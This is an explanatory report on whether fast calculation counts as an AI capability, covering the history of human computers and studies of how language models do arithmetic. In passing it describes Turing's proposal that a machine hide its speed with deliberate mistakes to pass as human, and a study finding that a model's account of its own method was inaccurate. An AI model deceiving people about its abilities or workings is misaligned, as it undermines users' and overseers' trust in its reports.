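# Do Computing Speed and Large-Scale Data Processing Count as AI Capabilities?

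## What is in dispute?

A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster than any person can, but few people would call it a superhuman artificial intelligence (AI). *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading machine intelligence, puts calculator software on its bottom level, "No AI". Large language models, the trained programs behind chatbots, can take in several books within seconds, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, counts this as an advantage of AI over people. Speed is therefore treated as an AI capability in language models but not in calculators, although both are fast because of their electronics.

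The dispute is over whether it makes sense to distinguish AI abilities from those of computers in general. Quick calculation and scanning huge amounts of data may be AI abilities, or they may be general computer abilities that AI programs use.

### The calculator puzzle

Common usage cannot settle the question. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that if common usage fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll would decide whether machines think, which he called absurd.

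In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993), the philosopher Larry Hauser argued that calculating is thinking, that his calculator, Cal, calculates, and that Cal therefore thinks. Most people accept both premises and reject the conclusion, so Hauser answered the usual objections. One is that thinking requires consciousness or free will. He replied that nobody could then check that other people think either. Another is that Cal's symbols may mean something only to its user. He replied that numerals need very little contact with the world to stand for numbers, and that counting key presses would be enough. A third is that a thinker needs many connected abilities, and Cal has one. Hauser responded with the example of Sparky, a laptop that can do many other things but is programmed to add by exactly Cal's procedure. He found it odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal does not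 when both carry out the same steps.

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) includes comments on the essay by the computer scientist William Rapaport, who distinguishes two senses of "thinking". A thing thinks in the minimal sense if it has at least one mental ability, as Cal does, and in the maximal sense if it has all or most of them, which Cal does not. In Rapaport's view, Sparky also fails to think in the maximal sense, because its word processor is not a mental ability and, in any case, is not connected to its adding program.

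Rapaport's distinction probably explains much of the reluctance about the calculator, because people hear "superhuman AI" as a claim about a broad range of abilities. But speed plays no part in the exchange. Hauser's argument would apply equally to a calculator that took an hour over each sum. Even someone who agrees with him about Cal still has to decide what to credit when a machine does a sum fast, and that requires separate names for the parts of a computer.

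### The machine and what runs on it

When a phone translates a menu, its *hardware* is the processor and memory. This hardware is general-purpose because the same chip also plays music and keeps the calendar. The *program* is the set of instructions that the chip follows. People write some programs line by line. Others come from training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the output fits a set of examples. The trained network by itself, without tools, is the *model*. The *system* is everything that works together to translate the menu: the model, the camera software, the chip, and perhaps an online dictionary. A *capability* is what a system can do on a stated task under stated conditions.

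"Fast" can also refer to either *latency*, the time between an input and the response to it, or *throughput*, the amount of work finished per unit of time. A company can increase throughput by running a thousand copies of a chatbot to answer a thousand people at once, but this doesn't reduce latency, so nobody gets an answer sooner. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction between speeding up one chain of steps and running more steps in parallel.

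A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, given enough time. Its processor carries out only a small set of operations, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, copying a number from one place in memory to another, or skipping to a different instruction. Every program is a long list of these operations. The list is stored in memory as numbers, so replacing it makes the same machine do a different job without any rewiring. Hauser quotes Turing's statement that digital computers "can mimic any discrete state machine", meaning any device that moves in definite steps from one state to the next. Educative's *Humans vs. Computers*, a lesson from an online course on neural networks, gives the example of rebuilding a frame of streamed video, which takes arithmetic not much harder than school sums, repeated many times.

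A chip that can perform a billion additions a second can do so for a payroll program, a video player or a neural network. The same AI can also run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Raw speed comes from the machine, and people disagree about whether it should count as an AI capability.

### Who gets the credit

On the *whole-system view*, an AI system deserves credit for whatever it does, wherever the ability comes from. Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, a page for general readers, is close to this view. It starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, then lists computers' advantages: better memory, quick gathering of information from many digital sources, no need for sleep, and no mathematical errors. The list is reasonable under that definition, because speed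 and memory help achieve goals. But the page credits these advantages to "computers" and then, in the same paragraph, turns to the limits of "most AI systems", as if the two were the same thing.

Genewein and colleagues make a more careful case, listing input and output speed, processing speed and working memory among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. They acknowledge that people can use faster computers too, but argue that AI will benefit disproportionately. That seems right, if only because a person with a faster computer still reads the results at the same pace. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building such systems, also lists speed, along with generality and quality, among the ways AI might outperform people.

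The *program-only view* credits AI only with what the program or model adds to the machine. The Educative lesson says that adding up millions of numbers a second "may be impressive, but it isn't artificial intelligence", because addition only requires following very basic instructions, which the electronics do. On this view, many comparisons between computers and brains have nothing to do with AI. For example, Scientific American's *Computers versus Brains* declared that computers had already won in calculating speed and storage. It cited Fujitsu's K, then the most powerful supercomputer, which computed four times as fast as a brain and held ten times as much data, regardless of what program it was running.

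This view is attractive because it does not count a new chip as a discovery in AI. But it is difficult to separate what the program adds from what the hardware adds. A program does nothing without a machine, so "what the program adds" only has meaning relative to a baseline, such as another program on the same machine. A trained model is also the product of an enormous amount of computing, so some of the hardware's work is already inside it. Time quotes Shlomo Maital, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, giving both answers about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that it was not intelligent, because it simply calculated an enormous number of possible moves: "Speed is not intelligence." He also wrote that it was intelligent, because it picked the best move well enough to beat Kasparov. The two answers are hard to separate, since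 calculating all those moves was a large part of how Deep Blue picked the best one.

One way to avoid the subtraction is to report speed separately from capability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take this *separate-measure view* in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind proposal. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and speed is not one of them. They call speed partly cognitive, because a system that picks a better strategy solves a problem sooner, but it also depends on the hardware and the network connection. They still want evaluators to measure it across every faculty, because a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

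Burnell and colleagues do not treat everything outside the model this way. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Speed can also affect other scores even when it is reported in a separate column. On any test with a time limit, a faster machine can finish more questions and so get a higher accuracy score.

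### Two comparisons

Experiments can address part of this dispute. Researchers can run different programs on the same machine to see what the program contributes (a *fixed-hardware comparison*), or run one program on different machines to see what the hardware contributes (a *fixed-program comparison*).

Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021) compares two computers that try to solve x + 2 = 5 by trial. A supercomputer runs a program that tries only negative numbers, so it never finds the answer. A pocket calculator runs a program that counts up from 0 and succeeds on the fourth attempt. If the programs are swapped, the supercomputer finds the answer almost at once and the calculator never does. The program determines whether either machine succeeds, and faster hardware only shortens the wait when the program can find the answer.

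The example overstates the program's contribution, however, because the number is small and there is no deadline. Suppose the equation were x + 2 = 5,000,000,000, with a deadline of one minute. Counting upward from 0 takes about five billion attempts. A machine that makes a billion attempts a second finishes in five seconds, and one that makes a thousand a second needs 58 days. Both machines run the same correct program, so the hardware determines whether it meets the deadline. A program that subtracted 2 from both sides would let the slow machine meet it too. So neither comparison shows what share of the credit belongs to hardware in general, because that share depends on the task, the deadline and the programs being compared.

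Running time also depends on software, not just hardware. *A Visual Guide to How Memory Really Works* (abhisheklearn12, 2026) describes two programs that perform the same number of additions on the same data and the same chip, yet one can take ten times as long because of how it moves the data. Comparing running times on fixed hardware captures this software effect, which a count of the chip's operations per second would miss.

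### What "superhuman" leaves out

*Superhuman* here means better than every person at a stated task. A calculator is superhuman at multiplying large numbers, but not at working out from a written problem which numbers to multiply. Even at multiplying, a careful person with a pencil and enough time will get the same answer, so the calculator's lead depends on a time limit or a large number of calculations. The lead mostly disappears if the person has a calculator too. A claim that a system is superhuman therefore has to name the task, the time limit, the tools and the group of people it is compared with.

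*Machine Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, a short online note, argues that asking vaguely whether computers will surpass humans is not useful, because they already have on many specific tasks. Its example is searching for a keyword in a book of 10,000 pages, where a computer easily beats a person.

The comparison group is easier to overlook. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) takes for granted that machines easily beat people at arithmetic and tasks that require vast memory, and examines claims that they had also overtaken people at understanding language. The best systems of the time outscored people on six of the ten language tests in SuperGLUE. But the human score on one test came from 100 questions, about 3 percent of the set that the systems answered, and on another the people were online workers earning $3.60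 an hour. For SQuAD, a separate reading test, the organisers advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes. The paper contrasts these comparisons with Deep Blue's, which was against the world chess champion. The scores are years out of date, but similar problems with the human scores could spoil a comparison made today.

Researchers who do name the group choose very different ones. Morris and colleagues rank a system against adults who already have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the system. For "superintelligence", Genewein and colleagues set the bar at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because people with unrestricted tools could,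 in principle, match a superintelligence at anything by building one and handing it the task.

### What depends on the answer

Claims about AI progress depend on which view one holds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The last figure means that programs need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance. Multiplying the three rates and rounding down gives tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. Someone who holds the whole-system view can credit AI with whatever abilities all of this growth brings. On the program-only view, the gain in efficiency clearly counts, but buying more chips counts only when a company uses them to train a better model.

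Whether a risk assessment needs to separate the hardware's contribution from the model's depends on who is making it. A bank under attack has to defend against the whole system at the speed it runs, so it doesn't need to separate them. A government deciding where to intervene needs to know which contributes more. If the danger comes mostly from hardware, limits on chips would reduce it. If it comes mostly from the model, a stolen copy on ordinary machines is nearly as dangerous as the original.

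Morris and colleagues want shared definitions partly to give policymakers clear criteria. Legislators also need definitions to specify which software a statute covers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, relies on a definition of "AI system". If fast arithmetic were enough to meet such a definition, the law would cover spreadsheets and cash registers.

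## Did fast arithmetic ever count as intelligence?

Quick calculation once counted as a sign of intelligence, at least in children. The mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss and the physicist André-Marie Ampère were calculating prodigies, and people told stories about their childhood feats as early evidence of genius. By the late nineteenth century, people with the same talent were performing in variety shows. The historian of science Lorraine Daston (2017) describes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* how calculation sank from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970.

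The reason for this change affects whether AI should get credit for computing speed. Refusing to count speed today may be the same prejudice if people stopped respecting arithmetic only because machines could do it, but it may be justified if they learned something about arithmetic itself.

### Logarithms made like pins

In the eighteenth century, calculation could seem like a tool for the most serious questions. *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (Daston, 2007) describes how the Marquis de Condorcet calculated the acceptable risk of a false conviction in a just society in 1785 and expressed it as a probability of 0.999993. Arithmetic was only part of that achievement, because Condorcet first had to put a question about justice into mathematical form.

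A few years later, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony gave these two kinds of work to different people. In 1791 he began calculating the logarithms of the numbers up to 200,000, to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so printed tables of them were useful for long calculations. Prony realised that he would not live long enough to finish, even with three or four skilled helpers. After reading Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, he decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

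The English mathematician Charles Babbage described the three groups in the workforce in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers and handed out the work. Sixty to eighty workers then did the sums using only addition and subtraction, which was all the arithmetic nine-tenths of them knew.

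Babbage used a table of squares to explain how a mathematical table could be made by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and each of these gaps is 2 more than the one before. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to the last gap to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. The worker never has to multiply, or even to know what a square is. The same method works for at least part of nearly any table that follows a mathematical rule, once somebody has supplied the first few numbers.

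Each of Prony's workers did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day, according to Daston. A chip that performs a billion additions a second would do the daily work of all eighty workers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". Babbage repeated the observation and expected a calculating engine to replace the whole group. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because it is a manager's impression with no count of errors to support it. Babbage also changed the observation when he repeated it. He compared the workers by how much arithmetic they knew, and an intelligent person may never have had the chance to learn multiplication. But the tables do show that people can do long calculations without understanding what they are for, which was all that Babbage's plan for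 a machine required.

Daston thinks the middle group deserves more attention. These seven or eight people broke a complicated formula into simple steps anyone could follow, which is roughly what a programmer does. The workers below them did the job of the hardware. Prony's workshop therefore reflected something like the program-only view long before anyone could buy a reliable calculating machine.

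### The fall of the prodigies

The Arithmometer, the first calculating machine sturdy enough to sell, dates from 1820 but came into wide use only in the 1870s. Over the following decades, psychologists and mathematicians revised their opinion of calculating prodigies. They argued that great mathematicians were rarely brilliant at calculation, and that people who were brilliant at it were even less likely to be great mathematicians.

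The French psychologist Alfred Binet tested two prodigies in the 1890s. He had one of them compete against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store, who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet concluded that the prodigies' real gifts were memory and attention, at least for numbers. The result fits his conclusion, since longer problems have more intermediate figures to remember. But two prodigies and some historical anecdotes are a small sample. Daston also points out that the arguments against prodigies were prominent in books about calculating machines, so the machines probably influenced the verdict somewhat.

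Babbage remarked that labour like that of Prony's adders was always cheap, and when offices brought in machines, they hired low-paid women to operate them. Yet the work took concentration. The head of accounting at a French railway thought that nobody could punch cards for more than six and a half hours a day, or for more than fourteen days in a row. Psychologists of the time even considered the ability to keep one's attention on a dull task the highest expression of consciousness. But people need attention for arithmetic because they make mistakes when their minds wander. Gears can do the same sums without attention, so the need for it seems to come from the human calculator rather than from arithmetic itself.

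Machines also created new work for the people in charge. At the British *Nautical Almanac*, which publishes astronomical tables for navigators, one man used to calculate the Moon's transits and hand in the results four or five months later. After the almanac's office bought calculating machines, the same job took six or seven people, with 100 to 120 sets of instructions between them. Preparing the work now made up 20 or 30 percent of the whole calculation, though the new methods were still at least 20 percent cheaper. Daston calls this kind of planning a rehearsal for computer programming. In her account, the people who calculated came to seem mechanical, but the machines did not come to seem intelligent.

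### An engine that originates nothing

Babbage planned two machines. The Difference Engine would have made tables by repeated addition, as Prony's workers did. The Analytical Engine, which he never built, would have followed instructions on punched cards and so could have carried out any calculation someone knew how to describe. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about it by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer. *Sketch of the Analytical Engine* (Menabrea and Lovelace, 1843) begins by dividing mathematics into a mechanical part, which follows fixed rules, and a part that requires reasoning.

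Lovelace kept to that division in *Notes by the Translator*, her much longer commentary on the article. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but could not discover mathematical truths for itself. She still ranked it far above the Difference Engine, which could only add. Its generality impressed her. She suggested that the engine might compose music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form.

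Lovelace also valued speed and accuracy. Some calculations are too long for anyone to finish in practice, and she thought the engine might make their results available for the first time. To illustrate human error, she noted that astronomers had published competing values for about 295 of the numbers that describe the Moon's orbit. Fourteen differed even in whether they were positive or negative, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. A machine could remove the calculation errors from such a list without originating anything.

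### Turing's slow machine

A century later, Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and then answers 105621.

The correct answer is 105721. Turing does not mention the mistake, which a person might easily make by forgetting to carry a 1 from the tens column to the hundreds. A computer of 1950 would not have needed the pause. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He never says outright that the machine is answering, but a delay and a plausible mistake would help it pass for a person.

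In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing answered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine in his imitation game by setting it sums, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, chosen to confuse the interrogator. This takes more skill than adding does, because a random wrong digit would look suspicious. To hide its speed and accuracy, the program would need some knowledge of the mistakes people make in arithmetic and how long they take to do it.

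Speed could still be part of intelligence. Turing's game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, so any ability that people lack counts against it. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail too, "given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". He also raised what he called a very strong objection, that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's. He answered only that this would not matter if a machine did play the game well. Passing is therefore evidence of thought, but failing because of fast arithmetic is not evidence either way.

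Turing expected the problem of making machines intelligent to be mainly one of programming rather than speed, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did. In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who described the paper as propaganda for the idea that computers were "not merely calculating engines". Turing thought that intelligent behaviour probably departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation.

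But Turing also defended calculation against people who looked down on it. In reply to a version of Lovelace's remark, that a machine can never surprise anyone, he said that machines surprised him all the time. He blamed the opposite belief on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, which would leave no merit in working out the consequences. Because people don't see all the consequences at once, a machine that works them out may supply something its programmer did not have.

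### The AI effect

Turing predicted that sceptics who were told how a machine did something would think the method "really rather base". Researchers now call a broader version of this reaction the *AI effect*, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *Machines Who Think* (McCorduck, 1979), a history of the field, described it as a recurring pattern. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as just computation once they understand it. He was not claiming that computation is the whole of intelligence, and in *Beyond Computation* (Brooks, 2002) he worried that people had become too "computation-centric".

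The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the pattern: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Packt's *Always one step ahead*, a chapter from a programming book, illustrates it with A* search, a method of finding a short route through a map. A* was a new AI technique in the 1960s, but programmers now treat it as ordinary software. Critics of Deep Blue similarly attributed its victory to brute force, meaning that it examined very many possibilities with little selection.

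Arithmetic looks like an early case of people redefining intelligence after a machine succeeds. When the Astronomical Society gave Babbage a gold medal in the 1820s, its president praised him for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process". People evidently still considered calculation intellectual then, but after another century of machines they no longer did. If people revise the definition after every success, no machine can ever meet it, and refusing to count speed as an AI capability would be one more revision.

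Prejudice against machines doesn't fully explain why people came to think less of calculation. Prony called his workers' methods "purely mechanical" when they were using quill pens, so the change began before there were machines to do the work. People who calculated lost standing too, including prodigies, whose reputation for genius would have survived a simple bias against machines.

There was also a good reason to stop counting fast arithmetic as intelligence. When a child multiplies long numbers quickly, a teacher may guess that the child will be good at other mathematics, and the guess is sometimes right. The same guess about a calculator is always wrong, because it can only do arithmetic. People had taken arithmetic as evidence of wider abilities, and they learned from calculators that it can exist without them. Revising the definition of intelligence in response is no more suspicious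 than revising a medical test that turns out to give false positives.

Even McCorduck's standard excludes simple sums. She counts a program as thinking when it makes difficult judgements usually left to experts and chooses among plausible alternatives. A sum has one right answer and a fixed procedure for reaching it, so the program has no alternatives to choose among.

Some sceptics deny that they have moved the goalposts. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay by one of them in The American Scholar, reads Lovelace's remark as saying both that a computer can do *only* what people know how to instruct it to do and that it can do *all* of it. A critic who accepts both claims expects computers to keep producing amazing feats, and can consistently credit each one to the people who worked out the instructions. But no feat could ever count against this position. It also fits trained programs badly.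 Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. If so, it is hard to say that the teacher knew how to instruct the machine to produce the result.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues instead that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. The researchers who coined it in a 1955 grant proposal needed one name for a collection of diverse problems. If so, the term never had fixed criteria, and people could stop applying it to A* search without changing their minds about intelligence. This doesn't explain why arithmetic stopped counting as intelligence, which happened long before the term existed.

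The case for discovery is stronger for arithmetic than for speed in general. Prony's workers showed that doing a sum correctly takes little understanding, whether it is done quickly or slowly. That leaves open whether doing a great many sums quickly amounts to anything more. Prony could not have finished his tables alone in a lifetime, but eighty people adding in parallel made them possible. Babbage greatly admired the tables but called the workers' part almost mechanical.

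## Does a language model inherit the arithmetic speed of its chips?

A language model can't simply draw on its chips' ability to multiply correctly billions of times a second, because the chips do those multiplications to run the model. Language models have often worked out from a paragraph of text which numbers to multiply and then given the wrong product. Prony's workers had the opposite weakness, since they could add correctly without knowing what the sums were for.

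### 140 billion operations for one token

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training. A *dense* model uses every weight to process each token. The chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, so each weight requires two operations. A dense model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives a looser figure of "billions of computations" for every word.

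The same chip can multiply two nine-digit numbers in a single operation. When someone asks the model for 47 × 36, the chip does about 70 billion multiplications for each token of the answer. These multiply the model's weights by other numbers inside the model, not 47 by 36, so the chip can do them all correctly while the model's answer is wrong.

Software cuts the question into tokens, so "47" reaches the model as an entry in a vocabulary list, just as "cat" does, rather than as a quantity. The model looks up a long list of numbers that it learned for each entry. Successive layers of weights transform these lists, and the last layer gives a score to every token that could come next. The model answers 1692 only if training has shaped the weights so that the right tokens get the highest scores.

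Both comparisons from the start of the report give clear results here. Moving the model to a chip that is twice as fast produces the same wrong answer in half the time, while running a calculator program on the original chip produces the right answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features activated which others.

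"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is the correct answer, 95. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, but the method taught in schools doesn't include the rough estimate.

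When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, but they found no sign of that method inside the model. They say the model learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of how it calculates.

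Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three smaller models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. GPT-J got about one sum in five wrong, even though the hardware it ran on adds correctly every time.

These models represent a number as a position along a line and on four dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. A number *a* on a dial with *T* marks has the coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). The line and the dials together form a kind of helix. To add 59 to 36, the ten-mark dial starts at 6 and turns 59 marks, almost six full turns, to 5. The two-mark dial shows whether the answer is odd or even, and the hundred-mark dial ends at 95.

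GPT-J does this in four steps:

1. It represents each of the two numbers as a helix at that number's own place in the text.
2. Parts of the network that move information between tokens, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark erased it from the model's internal state. This hurt addition about as much as erasing everything the model had stored at that point. The helix explains some other tasks less well, including whole-number division. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their tools give satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The details may change, but neither investigation found a model handing the problem directly to the chip's adder. The models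 had to learn addition, and they learned methods that no programmer would choose.

### Lost carries in long sums

Combining estimates with memorised digits can work for two-digit numbers, but longer sums need many carries in a row. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They tested 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

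Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 percent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent of those by GPT-5. One is misaligning the numbers, as if one of them had been written a column too far to the left. The way numbers are split into tokens may be part of the cause. GPT-5's tokens group digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and the model did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. But models that process one digit at a time misaligned numbers even more often, so splitting up the groups would not fix the problem.

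The other mistake is a wrong carry in a borderline column. The models confused columns that add up to 10, which need a carry, with columns that add up to 9, which don't. Bie and colleagues found that a simple formula often fits these errors. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sum of two 75-digit numbers typically has 15 borderline columns, so a model that gets each one right 95 percent of the time would get about 46 percent of the sums right.

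Turing thought a machine would need special programming to make human-looking mistakes in arithmetic. These models dropped carries without anyone programming them to.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Researchers have known about these failures for years. *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, describes how badly *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, combine many small steps. Bie and colleagues cite it, among other papers.

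Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied this question using a very small, two-layer transformer. They trained it on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers and tested it on 1,000 new ones. With standard training, which shows only the problem and the answer, it got less than 1 percent of the products right. A twelve-layer network did no better, although it performs many more operations for each token.

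The model did get about 81 percent of the individual digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit, but never the four between the hundreds digit and the highest. Those middle digits depend on the most information. If the digits of the two numbers are *a*₀ to *a*₃ and *b*₀ to *b*₃, starting from the units, the units digit of the product depends only on *a*₀ × *b*₀. The thousands digit depends on *a*₀*b*₃, *a*₁*b*₂, *a*₂*b*₁ and *a*₃*b*₀, plus a carry from six more products in the lower columns. The model would have had to learn to combine ten products to write that one digit, and standard training stalled before it did.

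Bai and colleagues then changed only the training. They first showed the network written-out intermediate steps, then removed a few more each round until only the question and the answer remained. The network got 100 percent right. It had learned to store the products of pairs of digits at earlier tokens and retrieve them later. In another version, they kept the standard examples but also trained the network to predict the running total in each column, and it reached 99 percent. The successful and failed networks were the same size and could run on the same chip, so hardware can't explain the difference between under 1 percent and 100 percent.

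*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this explanation. It attributes the difficulty to the custom of feeding numbers to a network as a single line of digits. In a two-dimensional layout, as on a school worksheet, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. That is a strong objection to calling multiplication inherently hard for neural networks. The layout doesn't help an ordinary language model much, because its text still arrives as a line. But if 321 parameters can do with the right layout what billions could not do without it, the larger models didn't fail for lack of computing power.

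In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as pictures and, where possible, as speech. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so misreading doesn't explain why they often failed to multiply them. Balter and colleagues scored difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits. For example, 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy often fell almost to zero above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros.

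### Working it out in writing

Models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working. A model performs a roughly fixed number of operations per token, so the 70-billion-parameter model performs about 14 trillion operations over a hundred tokens of working, compared with 140 billion for a single token. It can also read back what it has written instead of holding every partial result internally. A faster chip can therefore improve a model's arithmetic indirectly, by letting it write more working before a deadline.

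In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models could set up the expression for a word problem and whether they could calculate it. For example, one problem asks what Weng earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour, so the expression is 12 × (50/60) and the answer is 10. Without written working, the models were better at setting up the expression than at calculating it. Written working raised their accuracy at calculation by an average of 58.7 percentage points, but at setting up the expression by only 17.6 points, or 6.7 when letters replaced the numbers. Someone who saw only the models' wrong final answers would therefore have underestimated how well they understood the problems. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger ones.

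Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that each step is right. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which the small model Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79. It correctly finds 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but adds them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After more training, it gets the sum right.

The best models have improved quickly. In May 2025, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, an informal test of 67 models, found that on average they answered 12 × 12 correctly 96 percent of the time, a product of two six-digit numbers 24 percent of the time, and a product of two seven-digit numbers 10 percent of the time. In a June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math*, the same tester reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including five attempts at 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. That problem scores 324 on Balter and colleagues' scale, far above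 the point where the models in their study failed. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, another newer model, got only 10 of the 35. The 35 answers covered only seven different problems, and Bai and colleagues caution that commercial models that multiply well may be using tools that users don't see. Even so, it would be wrong to say that language models can't multiply long numbers.

In the earlier test, conventional software also produced a wrong answer. The tester had computed the answer key in JavaScript, a programming language whose ordinary numbers are exact only to about sixteen digits. JavaScript rounded the eighteen-digit answer to the nine-digit problem, so a model that answered correctly in 2025 would have been marked wrong. A program that sends its numbers straight to the chip's multiplier can still give a wrong answer if the programmer chooses a number type that is not precise enough.

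### Handing the sum to a calculator

The usual way to give a model reliable arithmetic is to let it call a tool. The model writes an expression or a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's text. The chip handles the numbers in the question as quantities only when that software runs.

Bie and colleagues' test included a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually added the numbers with a few lines of Python, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall far as the numbers grew. It still made some mistakes because it either didn't run code or copied the result wrongly.

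In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a calculator to GPT-5.5 and six open models, whose weights anyone can download. One task was to square numbers of up to 40 digits. Almost no open model could do this reliably unaided, but with the calculator four of the six solved nearly every problem. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, called the calculator on all 1,000 problems and got none right. The calculator worked, so the model must have failed either to enter the right calculation or to use the result.

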